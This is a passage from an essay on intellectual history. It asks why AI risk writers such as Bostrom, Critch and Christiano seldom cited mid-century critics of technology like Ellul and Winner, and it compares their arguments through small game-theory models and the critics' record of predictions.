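- Transhumanism: there is great value in the richer and longer lives that posthuman beings could lead.
- Total utilitarianism: the more happy lives there are in the universe, the better, whoever lives them.
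- Strong longtermism: the best choice is often the one with the best expected effects on the very distant future.

Together these ideas imply that it would be a disaster if humanity failed to reach its technological potential. Bostrom's standard for success is "technological maturity", a stable state with close to the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without any major new technology, this would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

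Ellul came closest to proposing a remedy with what he called an ethics of nonpower. As The New Atlantis describes it, people would agree not to do everything they are capable of, in private life and in public. If everyone adopted this ethic permanently, humanity would never reach technological maturity, and that outcome is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Even if Ellul had written more politely and cautiously, he would still have recommended something that a strict follower of that definition was trying to prevent.

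Yet Cremer and Kemp also criticise the approach for an apparent commitment to technological determinism. If they are right, its followers already accepted much of what the critics said about how technology develops, and rejected only the conclusion that this is bad. Kevin Kelly, for example, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, was a great enthusiast for technology, but in 2010 he compared it to "a very complex organism that often follows its own urges". A transhumanist could have adopted the theory of Ellul or Winner without the despair, as economists who dislike Marx's politics still use some of his analysis.

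Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type and say that many publications share only some of its beliefs. The diagnosis fits Bostrom better than Critch, because one can object to Critch's production web, which uses up what people need to live, without holding any view about posthuman happiness. Yet Critch's omission of Ellul is harder to explain than Bostrom's.

### Transhumanists who did cite the critics

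At least three articles in transhumanist publications mentioned the critics, which suggests that transhumanists' hopes for technology did not stop them from reading the critics.

*Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux 2009) appeared in the same journal as Bostrom's "Existential Risks" and cited Winner's *Autonomous Technology* on unintended consequences. Verdoux argued that transhumanists took progress for granted without analysing the idea, and that they counted the problems technology had solved without asking where those problems came from. Before 1945, he said, there were one or two kinds of existential risk, chiefly a large asteroid or comet, while Bostrom's list now had twenty-three, nearly all of them products of technology. This is a crude measure, since twenty unlikely dangers may add up to less risk than one likely danger, and Verdoux conceded that more kinds of risk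 need not mean more risk. He used Winner to argue that the worst dangers might be ones nobody had planned to prevent, and asked what nanotechnology's equivalent of global warming would be. He was a pessimist but remained a transhumanist, because he thought every alternative was even more dangerous.

Verdoux also shows that Bostrom's faith in progress was limited. In 2009 Bostrom suggested using the term "technological development" instead of "progress", because greater technical power does not necessarily make things better, even if it usually has so far.

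Four years later, *Objectifying Humans*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), discussed predictions of the Singularity "from the perspective of Jacques Ellul". The Singularity is the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding. Bostrom had helped to found the IEET, a transhumanist think tank.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, discussed Winner and Bostrom together in a 2015 article for the IEET. He found Bostrom's fear of superintelligence "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treated risk only as a threat and never as an opportunity. He said people had already discussed Bostrom's scenario, with more sophistication, as runaway technology, and he called Winner's book the classic statement. Fuller wrote that people at that time feared becoming like machines more than they feared being dominated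 by them.

Fuller took from Winner the lesson that people come to want whatever world they think is most likely, because it makes them feel secure. This is close to reverse adaptation, which Winner had described as a loss of human purpose, but Fuller, peculiarly, treated it mostly as a way of surviving. In his account, people have coped with a great upheaval if they, or perhaps their children, have changed their values enough to approve of it. He admitted that those who died on the way, or who kept their old values, might see it differently. He also unfairly accused Bostrom of refusing to consider that a human mind might exist outside a human body. Bostrom's history of transhumanism explains step by step how someone might copy a mind into a computer.

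Even so, the article plainly told readers of *Superintelligence* that Winner had raised its concerns first, and it did so on the website of an institute Bostrom had helped to start. Critch and Krueger still didn't cite Winner five years later. Fuller and Verdoux show that a person could hope for a posthuman future and use *Autonomous Technology*. But neither belonged to the circle around LessWrong, so their example doesn't show how Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser would have reacted to the book.

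### Wanting AI stopped

Many AI risk writers wanted to slow or stop the technology they knew best, which counts against the idea that they were too fond of technology to read its critics. In 2005, Bostrom wrote that it could be "a crime against humanity" to build a superintelligent machine without a thorough analysis of the risks and adequate safety features. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Stuart Russell signed it. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Agreeing not to build something that one could build is very close to Ellul's ethics of nonpower.

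The objection is sound, but weaker for the early years. The most prominent calls to stop came in 2023, when the writers had already been leaving out the critics for two decades. For much of that time, Yudkowsky's institute hoped to design a safe superintelligence itself.

Most of these writers also saw AI as an exception to their support for technology. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom reprinted with his history, says it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", or for advanced technology to destroy intelligent life. In 2008, Yudkowsky feared AI but still thought drug regulators did more harm than good. Ellul criticized technology as a whole and did not treat thinking machines as a special case.

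A writer who wanted engineers to take AI risk seriously had to convince them that he was not simply against machines, and citing Ellul would have made that harder. The tone explanation is more plausible in this narrower form, in which AI risk writers tolerated gloom but did not want to be mistaken for Luddites. It would also explain why they were comfortable citing Wiener and Joy. The evidence is thin, though. The clearest sign of such a fear is Yudkowsky's memory of his embarrassment in the late 1990s, and he was afraid of resembling moderates who wanted sensible regulation rather than Luddites.

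## Comparing the arguments, in prose and in formal models

Two of the proposed explanations are about the arguments themselves. One is that AI risk writers wanted formal models, while the critics wrote essays. The other is that the two groups argued for such different things that there was nothing to borrow. Restating Ellul in terms that Bostrom's readers would accept can show how much truth there is in each.

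### Rewriting Ellul for Bostrom's readers

*Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) compares Ellul's account with the warnings of Bostrom and of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Heystee thinks these warnings treat something that has already happened as a future event, because the pursuit of efficiency, rather than human purposes, already organises society.

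Ellul constantly writes that technique does one thing or requires another, as if it were a being with a life of its own. Heystee says that Ellul did not mean this literally. But this way of writing does not suit "the mode of discourse favored by Bostrom and the like", so to make his argument Heystee made modest efforts to "de-hypostasize" Ellul, which means to stop treating an abstraction as a thing.

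He did this with automatism, Ellul's claim that measurement leaves nothing to choose. In Ellul's style, technique selects the most efficient method. Heystee writes instead that "the people involved measure and calculate matters mathematically", after which they have no more to decide than whether 4 is greater than 3. This version keeps the whole claim and is easier to test, since anyone can observe whether people choose the most efficient method.

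Autonomy is harder to rewrite, as Heystee admits. Ellul wrote that "technique tolerates no judgment from without". With people as the subject, this might become "people who do technical work never let a moral objection decide what they do". That is too strong, because some engineers refuse work on moral grounds. A defender of Ellul could reply that employers replace those engineers with others who have fewer scruples. That may well be true, but it is a new claim about competition between workers and between firms, and it needs separate evidence. Heystee remarks that Ellul made little effort to prove autonomy in the pages devoted to it, because he thought it followed from the other five characteristics. Readers can easily miss that a step is missing when technique is the subject of the sentence.

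Heystee's rewriting is direct evidence that Ellul's style was an obstacle, though it shows only what a scholar of Ellul expected Bostrom's readers to dislike. Heystee does not mention asking any of them.

The critics had their own objections to formal work. Winner complained in his introduction that social scientists usually wanted a "precise, manageable operational definition" of technology before they would discuss it, and that they saw Ellul as an example of what happens without one. He called much of their research "a triumph of instrumentation" and doubted that people would know what to do with new models if they had them. Readers looking for a model in his book would have learned within a few pages not to expect one.

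### A game with two firms

Part of Ellul's argument is nevertheless easy to turn into a small game. Two firms share a market worth 100 a year. Each can keep people in charge of its decisions or automate them. If both do the same, they split the market evenly. If only one automates, it decides faster and more cheaply than its rival and takes 80. Each firm's owners would give up 20 a year to avoid running a company that nobody understands, so automating costs them 20.

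| | Firm B keeps people | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps people | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| Firm A automates | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Suppose firm A expects B to keep people in charge. A gets 50 if it does the same, and 80 − 20 = 60 if it automates. Suppose instead that A expects B to automate. A then gets 20 if it keeps people in charge, and 50 − 20 = 30 if it automates too. Automating is better by 10 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B is in the same position, so both firms automate and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if neither had automated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950, four years before Ellul's book came out in French.

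The result does not depend on the exact figures. Let c measure how much each owner minds losing human control. A firm that automates first wins 30 from its rival, and the rival wins it back by automating too, so automating is dominant whenever c is less than 30. Once both have automated, each is worse off by c than if neither had. The trap therefore exists for any c between 0 and 30. If c were more than 30, neither firm would automate, and if c were 0, both would automate but neither would be worse off.

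The game reproduces the part of Ellul's argument that Merton had summarised for American readers, in which nobody intends or arranges the outcome. Neither owner is stupid or wicked. The game also reproduces automatism fairly well, since an owner who has done the calculation has nothing left to decide.

Modelers can also calculate remedies, which Ellul did not offer. A fine of more than 10 for automating would make it better to keep people in charge whatever the rival did, and both owners would vote for the fine. They might not need one if they competed in the same market every year. Suppose each threatens to automate for good as soon as the other does. A firm that breaks the truce gets 60 once and then 30 a year, instead of 50 a year. The truce can last if the owners value next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. It fails if one year's lead is enough to drive the rival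 out of business.

But the game leaves out reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. It keeps the owners' dislike of automation fixed at 20. Suppose instead that this dislike halves every year after both firms automate, as managers who remember the old way retire and the rest get used to the new one. It falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5, and each firm's payoff rises from 30 to 40, 45 and 47.5. After ten years the payoff is almost back at 50, although neither firm has changed how it works. An economist who looked only at the payoffs would conclude that the problem had gone away. Winner would consider this the worst stage, because the owners would no longer want what they had given up.

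A mathematician could easily add a rule for how the 20 shrinks. Somebody would then have to choose whether to judge the result by what the owners wanted at the start or by what they want now, and that choice cannot be derived from the model. Much of *Autonomous Technology* is about it.

### A race between teams

AI risk writers did build models of this kind. The best-known early one is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

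In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

In the simplest version no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

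s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. When µ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
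|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, enmity between teams and extra teams both predictably make a race more dangerous, although in one version extra teams can sometimes lower the risk. More surprisingly, information also increases the danger. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular rival to fear. An essayist would probably not have thought of this. People who preferred models to essays had some reason to, because models sometimes produced results they had not foreseen.

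The model is also further from Ellul's account than the two-firm game is. The teams' wishes never change, and the race ends when somebody finishes the first AI, so the model includes no society that could adapt to its machines. Much of its danger also comes from enmity. With e at 0, every team takes full precautions if nobody knows any capability or if everybody knows everybody's. If each team knows only its own, the formula still gives two teams a 33% chance of disaster when µ is 1, half the figure at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between groups or merging them: "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." Ellul's automatism works even on a single engineer with no rivals. In his account, teams that trusted each other completely but all looked for the most efficient method would still end up with what that method required.

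The report's seven references are all to work on AI or on information that is dangerous to spread, and none is to a critic. The lack of critics means little in such a short report. A version titled *Racing to the precipice* (2016) later appeared in the journal *AI and Society*.

### Dafoe's version of determinism

By then the political scientist Allan Dafoe had stated much of the critics' theory in terms a game theorist could use. His paper "On Technological Determinism" appeared in 2015 in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading journal of the field that had done most to discredit determinism. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly used the word as "a critic's term", to dismiss whole classes of claims. He wanted to give it a more useful meaning and to explain when and why determinist claims hold.

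He first clarified what people mean by technology, then sorted the claims called determinist. He counted a claim as determinist if it gives more weight than usual to two tendencies of technology, to develop autonomously and to shape society. Determinism is then a matter of degree, and a writer can accept one tendency without the other. Someone who thinks that television transformed politics, but that governments were free to regulate it differently, believes strongly in social shaping and hardly at all in autonomy. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability unless research stops, is about autonomy and not about what those capabilities do to people. Ellul strongly believed in both tendencies. Winner had already drawn some similar distinctions in 1977 by discussing determinism, the drift of unintended consequences and the "technological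 imperative" separately.

Dafoe then argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right under different conditions, depending mainly on scale. The study of the bicycle followed one device for a few decades, a scale at which the tastes of particular riders mattered a great deal. Ellul wrote about all techniques over two centuries. Japan's firearms fit both accounts, since its rulers could suppress guns while the country was isolated, but over a longer period guns spread to every country.

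This answers the sociologists' objection better than Ellul did, because with it a reader can predict where his claim should hold. But a determinist could still dismiss any counterexample as too small or too brief, which would make the thesis impossible to refute again. To avoid this, someone has to state the scale before looking at the cases.

Dafoe also proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition keep societies to certain paths. A state that rejects a technology that makes its neighbours richer or stronger will lose ground to them until it adopts the technology or they conquer it. Dafoe presented this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which technologies and the social arrangements around them vary and some combinations survive better than others. His opponents' theories can be special cases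 of it too. For example, if fashion or professional approval decides which combinations survive, people's tastes will steer technology, much as they did with the bicycle.

This kind of selection can restore some of what the two-firm game left out. A firm that holds out alone keeps 20 of the market. If it needs 25 to pay its bills, it closes. The remaining firms are those whose owners disliked automation least, so the average dislike falls even if no owner changes their mind. Over time, the ends that survive are the ones that suit the means. This is only part of what Winner meant, because in his examples the same institution's goals change, but it comes much closer than a single round of the game.

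Dafoe knew the critics' work, and by 2018 he was running AI governance research at Bostrom's institute. He had translated the most useful part of the critics' ideas before Christiano or Critch wrote about competition, and then joined their circle, so the missing citations can't be explained by saying the ideas were impossible to translate. But the translation took him a whole journal article, and a computer scientist who wanted a footnote would hardly have gone to that trouble. A good translation can also make the original less necessary, since a writer who has a theory of competition between states may see no need for Ellul's concept of technique, which also covers shaving and Montessori schools.

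### Two pieces of prose they admired

AI risk writers did not insist on formal models, since they warmly received *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay about a demon. The essay, posted on the blog Slate Star Codex, begins with Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Ginsberg blames Moloch, the god to whom people sacrificed children, for filling the world with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the rationalist community's most popular writers, uses the name for what he calls multipolar traps.

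Alexander gives fourteen examples, and the first is the prisoner's dilemma. In another, rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to look for food all day, and they leave more offspring than the others. After enough generations no rat makes art, although none of them wanted it to disappear. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and the competition for houses near good schools. In each, people compete for one thing and get the chance to sacrifice some other value for an advantage. Those who take it do well, and the rest copy them or fail. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the value has been lost.

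Alexander says four things have slowed this down so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws and customs. He thinks technology threatens all of them. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its workers tolerably as long as it needs them. Once somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better, nothing obliges the owner to care what happens to the workers.

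This is much nearer to Ellul than anything in the race model. It also makes a supernatural being the subject of sentence after sentence, the kind of personification that Heystee had removed from Ellul for Bostrom's readers. Alexander defended the device by saying that treating the system as an agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one. His readers evidently did not mind. A researcher at Bostrom's institute recommended the essay on LessWrong and said that the institute might do some work on the subject under a duller and more respectable name. In this case, the essay came first and prompted interest in formal research.

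Winner had quoted Ginsberg too, citing him in the introduction to *Autonomous Technology* as one of the radical critics of the technological society: "Ourselves caught in the giant machine are conditioned to its terms". So Alexander and Winner drew on the same poet for much the same complaint, thirty-seven years apart. Alexander names none of the six critics, though he says in passing that Marx seems to have understood these traps very well, and admits to knowing very little about Marx. One reader on LessWrong objected that he had left out a predecessor, Yuval Noah Harari's 2011 bestseller *Sapiens*.

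Alexander disagrees with Ellul about the remedy. He wants people to build a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, that shares human values and is strong enough to end all competition. Ellul would have seen such a machine as only more technique.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, one of the replies to *Meditations on Moloch*, appeared on the blog Nintil and suggests that the traps mostly go away if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. The two-firm game can test this. If each owner gives 95% of the weight to their own payoff and 5% to the rival's, automating is still the better choice. Owners would keep people in charge only if they gave the rival's payoff at least 25% of the weight. A weight of 5% would be enough only if the gain from automating were about 1.6 or less, instead of 10. A little concern for the rival can therefore prevent a trap when the gain is small, but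 Alexander was mostly worried about fierce competition.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* has no equations either. He argues by contrasting pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. He thinks some states may try to stop the process but "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", which is the mechanism Dafoe describes. LessWrong's editors highlighted the post, and dozens of later posts link to it. Near the top, Christiano wrote in brackets that none of his concerns were new, but he did not say who had raised them before.

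AI risk writers often cited informal prose by other authors on the points where the critics would have been relevant. That is strong evidence against the idea that they rejected the critics for writing essays. It is harder to rule out a weaker version, that they passed over the critics because the critics' arguments were harder to formalize. Alexander's essay contains a game that a reader can write down in a minute or two, and a machine learning researcher can see at once how to study Christiano's worry about measurement. Ellul's book also contains a game, which Merton extracted in a few lines, but readers have to find it among more than four hundred pages of other material.

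### Whether there was anything to borrow

Heystee wanted Bostrom's readers to learn from Ellul, but his paper contains most of the argument that Bostrom had no intellectual debt to Ellul. Heystee distinguishes "rogue" technology from technology that is "out of control". A rogue AI opposes people and frustrates their wishes. Technique, in his reading of Ellul, takes over their wishes, so they cooperate with it willingly and without conflict. Heystee then argues that Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety are wrong to look for a particular machine that somebody could confine or switch off, to believe that developers can still steer the technology, and to think that the danger lies in the future.

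One could just as well read these as describing a different subject. Bostrom was writing about a particular kind of machine that did not exist yet and that careful designers might be able to make safe. An author writing about such a machine has no obligation to cite a theory of society as a whole. Heystee does not claim that the theory refutes Bostrom, and says he is willing to defer to experts on how likely a rogue superintelligence is. He begins his own history of warnings about AI with Wiener in 1949 and brings in Ellul afterwards, as an outsider with something to add.

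The accusations do not fit the writers on competition well. Christiano's slow failure has no single machine at its centre, and he thinks there may be no particular moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Nobody could switch off Critch's production web. Of Heystee's three points, only the date of the danger still clearly separates Christiano and Critch from Ellul, and Heystee discusses neither of them. He also notes that the Center for AI Safety, one of his two targets, expects the pursuit of efficiency to override human safety, so it had already conceded part of Ellul's argument.

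Ellul and Critch differ more deeply on what drives the process. One characteristic Ellul attributes to technique is self-augmentation, in which each technical advance creates problems that only further technical advances can solve. Heystee applies this to AI. He thinks researchers developed image recognition because earlier technology had produced more data than people could process, and he says Ellul would rule out financial incentives as the cause. But in Critch's story, financial incentives drive the process, and there would be no production web if firms had no reason to fear being overtaken.

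The two accounts also lead to different advice. Ellul thought that nuclear research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could reach civilian power. If so, no treaty could have produced the power stations without the bomb. Someone who explains events by competition would say that the Americans built the bomb before power stations because they feared Germany would build one, so an agreement both sides trusted might have made a difference. The facts favour the explanation by competition here. Physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and the bomb got the money because of the war.

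Besides self-augmentation, Ellul argued that democracies must copy the methods of dictatorships or fall behind, and his reasoning there is the same as Christiano's or Critch's. Many actors each choose what works best, those who refuse lose out to those who do not, and the outcome is one that nobody chose. The claim that the arguments differ too much is therefore wrong about this part of the theory, though it is right about self-augmentation and about Ellul's view that all techniques form one whole. It is partly right about reverse adaptation. Christiano's figures come to guide decisions in place of the purposes they were supposed to serve, much as Winner's college entrance tests did. But in Christiano's story people mostly keep their old purposes and lose the power to act on them, while in Winner's the purposes change as well.

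Even where the reasoning is the same, the AI risk writers probably did not get it from Ellul. Game theorists had the prisoner's dilemma before he published, and Alexander puts it first on his list. Hendrycks reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary biology. An author who knew either field could quickly work out the argument about competition. They owed Ellul at most an acknowledgement that he had made the argument first.

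Whether an author's omission of the critics needs explaining depends on what the author was arguing. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter are mainly about sudden disasters or machines with goals of their own, so if they leave out the critics, irrelevance is enough to explain it. But irrelevance doesn't fully explain the omission by anyone who argued that competition would take control away from people. If it had been the only obstacle, the critics should have begun to appear in footnotes once such arguments became common, from about 2013 onwards. There must have been another reason by then, because the critics do not appear in the race model, *Meditations on Moloch*, or *What failure looks like*, and searches of Critch and Krueger, Hendrycks, and Critch and Russell have not found them either.

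The chronology is less tidy than this suggests. Bostrom had already written about competition between digital minds in 2004, and *Superintelligence* covers both the danger from a single machine and the danger from many competing ones. Alexander took from that book the idea of a dystopia without a dictator, which every citizen hates and nobody can end. Bostrom could have drawn on Ellul in the passages about competing machines, though he did not need him for the chapters on a single machine.

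Blog posts and an eight-page report are also weak evidence, since they were not surveys of a literature. The two long papers that Critch co-wrote matter more, because they cite widely and discuss at length how people lose control without anyone intending it. Critch and his co-authors could have worked out the argument about competition without the critics, but they might have taken from Winner the idea that what people want changes. When Critch and Krueger discuss Alice and her blog, they ask which roles humans could keep, but not whether Alice still wanted to write.

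## The critics' record of predictions

The fifth explanation is that the mid-century critics forecast disasters that did not come, so AI risk writers saw no reason to borrow even their good arguments. Testing this requires checking what the critics predicted. They gave few dates, and some of the best-known wrong forecasts of the period came from people who disagreed with them.

### Ellul and the year 2000

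The last chapter of *The Technological Society* lists wrong predictions about the year 2000 that Ellul took from *L'Express*, a Paris weekly that had printed forecasts by American and Soviet scientists. The scientists expected ordinary trips to the moon, entirely synthetic food, and a way to send knowledge straight into the nervous system as coded signals. Ellul repeated their forecasts to mock them. *The New Atlantis* calls the forecasts gross exaggerations, although genetic engineering and artificial reproduction have since moved partway toward what the scientists expected. A reader who remembered only that the chapter gets the year 2000 wrong would be blaming Ellul for optimism he was attacking.

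In that chapter, Ellul himself thought that only a totalitarian dictatorship could bring about the scientists' world, but he did not say that this world would come.

In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) also rejected gloomy fantasies of the future like Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, in which a computer runs a city and forbids emotion. He wrote that such a society "never will" exist. Bostrom would dispute that prediction, since *Superintelligence* warns of a machine that takes control of everything.

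### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The most famous failed forecast about automation from those years is *The Triple Revolution*. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, activists and trade unionists, sent this memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March 1964. Its three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the worldwide demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

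The committee argued that such machines could produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. But most people depended on jobs for their income, so workers replaced by machines could no longer afford what the machines made. The committee thought this had already begun. American unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% so far in the 1960s, and stood at about 30% among black teenagers. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. It predicted that if cybernation spread through services, as many experts expected, private employers would add no significant number of jobs in the coming years, and a permanent jobless class would form despite the abundance of goods.

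This was clearly wrong. Unemployment fell below 4% in 1966 and stayed there for the rest of the decade, and American private employers now have more than twice as many workers as in 1964. The committee had extrapolated from five years that included two recessions. It had warned that military and space spending was hiding the true level of unemployment, so a defender could attribute the late-1960s boom to the Vietnam War. But private employment kept growing in later decades, when military spending was a much smaller share of the economy. A similar forecast about AI could come true, though it would need better evidence than the committee had.

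None of the six critics signed the version reprinted that summer, which had 26 signers. (An archive of the papers of one signer, the chemist Linus Pauling, credits him and 34 co-authors.) But two other signers had links to the critics. W. H. Ferry worked at the Santa Barbara centre that had arranged the translation of Ellul's book, and Gerard Piel had contributed to the 1962 conference. One sentence in the text could almost be Ellul's, since it describes cybernation as rearranging the economy and society "to meet its own needs".

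The committee's conclusion was the opposite of Ellul's. It wanted the government to encourage cybernation, guarantee everyone an income, and use its licensing powers to control how fast the machines spread. It called cybernation "the road out of want" and thought democratically controlled planning bodies could direct the economy. Ellul denied that anyone could still direct the process, so the memorandum's failure is evidence against hopeful planners but hardly against him.

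### Sorting the critics' own claims

Like Ellul, Mumford and Marcuse made a few claims about the future. In his 1958 essay "The Highway and the City", Mumford wrote that Americans had voted for a vast motorway programme without knowing what they were doing. He thought they would find out within fifteen years, too late to repair all the damage to their cities and countryside. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse offered two contradictory hypotheses: that advanced industrial society could prevent fundamental change "for the foreseeable future", and that existing forces might break out and blow that society apart.

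| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul: democracies must copy the central control of dictatorships or fall behind | Clearly wrong | The Soviet Union had far more central control, fell behind and broke up in 1991 |
| Ellul: only a dictatorship could bring about the scientists' future | Clearly wrong about the parts that arrived | Democracies landed people on the moon and produced the first test-tube baby |
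| Mumford: Americans will discover within fifteen years what motorways do to cities | Arguably right | By 1973 protesters in San Francisco, Boston and New York had stopped several urban motorways, though drivers still rely on the network |
| Ellul: technique will spread to every country | Arguably right | Factories, computers and modern administration did spread almost everywhere, but they were already spreading in 1954 |
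| Ellul: organisations will get better at shaping what people believe and want | Arguably right | Advertisers and campaigns know far more about their audiences, but researchers dispute how many minds they change |
| Marcuse: society will contain fundamental change, or will fail to | Too vague | The two hypotheses cover every outcome |
| Mumford: people will become passive, "machine-conditioned" animals | Too vague | He gave no date and no way to recognise such a person |
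| Ellul: nobody can check or guide technique as a whole | Too vague | Treaties have stopped particular technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but Ellul allowed for that |

A defender of Ellul could challenge the first verdict by arguing that the Soviet Union lost because central planning was less efficient, which fits his theory that the more efficient method wins. This defense would save the theory, but Ellul would still have picked the wrong method. China has since combined one-party rule with rapid technical progress, so the weaker claim that a dictatorship can keep up is more plausible than it was in 1991.

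The American libertarian who reviewed Ellul for *Reason* rejected his view of the two superpowers while both still existed. He objected on moral and political grounds that the differences between "good guys and bad guys" were anything but superficial. He did not accuse Ellul of a failed forecast, and could hardly have done so then.

Elwell's assessment of Ellul's predictions is more favourable than the one in the table. He set out to check how well Ellul's theory had predicted the past sixty years and concludes that it "has held up well", citing the growth of large organisations since 1945 and their current use of surveillance systems, facial recognition and online tracking. These trends are real, but Elwell is an admirer of Ellul. He also presents Ellul as extending the work of the sociologist Max Weber, who had described people caught in an "iron cage" of economic and bureaucratic order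 half a century earlier. Anyone who had read Weber could have expected bureaucracies to keep growing, so their growth is weak evidence for what Ellul added.

Winner made fewer forecasts, and his example of college entrance tests has held up rather well. The College Board addressed the particular fault he reported by adding a written essay to its SAT in 2005, but dropped the essay in 2021. Meanwhile, American public schools came to use standardised tests far more. The New Atlantis describes the result much as Winner would have, saying that schools concentrate on better ways of meeting the standards and lose sight of what they were educating children for. Critics of the tests say that teachers "teach to the test", though supporters would answer that without tests nobody would notice which schools were failing.

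The vague claims are the hardest to judge fairly, because Ellul did not always act as if he believed his own. He campaigned to protect a stretch of French coast from mass tourism, which makes little sense if resistance is useless. The New Atlantis calls it unjust to label him a doomsayer and notes that he wrote in the early 1950s, soon after the war and during an arms race. Those circumstances may explain why he sounded so certain, but they do not make his claim easier to check.

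### Comfort and freedom

Life improved in the societies that the critics thought technology was enslaving. French life expectancy rose from about 68 years in 1954 to about 83 today, and incomes grew several times over. People also became freer. In 1965 married Frenchwomen gained the right to open a bank account without their husbands' consent. Greece, Portugal and Spain replaced dictatorships with elected governments in the 1970s, and much of eastern Europe followed after 1989. The tone of *The Technological Society* would not lead a reader to expect any of this.

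The critics had an answer, because they expected comfort and thought it was part of the problem. Marcuse opens his first chapter by claiming that a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevails in advanced industrial civilisation. Ellul thought the coming dictatorship would rely more on test tubes than on boots. In *Brave New World* (1932), Ellul's admirer Aldous Huxley had described a population both happy and enslaved. On this view, people accept the system because it shapes their wants and then satisfies them. The critics made this argument before the boom had run its course, so nobody can accuse them of inventing it to save a failed prediction.

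The answer works better for living standards than for political freedom. Marcuse had a reply about elections: "Free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves." But a Greek in 1975 could publish things that would have meant prison in 1973, and a theory in which this is a detail leaves out something that mattered a great deal to Greeks. The answer also makes the theory harder to test, because comfort seems to confirm it, as misery would have.

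This is less of a problem for Winner's reverse adaptation, because a historian can compare an institution's original purpose with its current one. The historian would need a record of what people wanted at the start. Asking them whether they are satisfied now will not settle the matter, since the owners in the two-firm game also ended up nearly satisfied.

### How people close to AI risk scored old forecasts

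Some people in or near the AI risk community have carefully checked old forecasts, but not the critics'. Holden Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) in response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. That argument would be hard to defend if long-range forecasts were always worthless.

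Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small research group, to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about future technology and were famous for entertaining fiction rather than accurate forecasts. Arb ignored the fiction and searched about a third of their essays, books and interviews. Karnofsky then counted only predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov did best. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and book passages on their telephone screens. He also expected cars to float a foot or two above the ground.

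Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for those about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture. The percentages below exclude ambiguous cases.

| Author | Technology alone: right / wrong | Share right | Economy or culture: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 | 73% | 12 / 25 | 32% |
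| Clarke | 85 / 82 | 51% | 44 / 66 | 40% |
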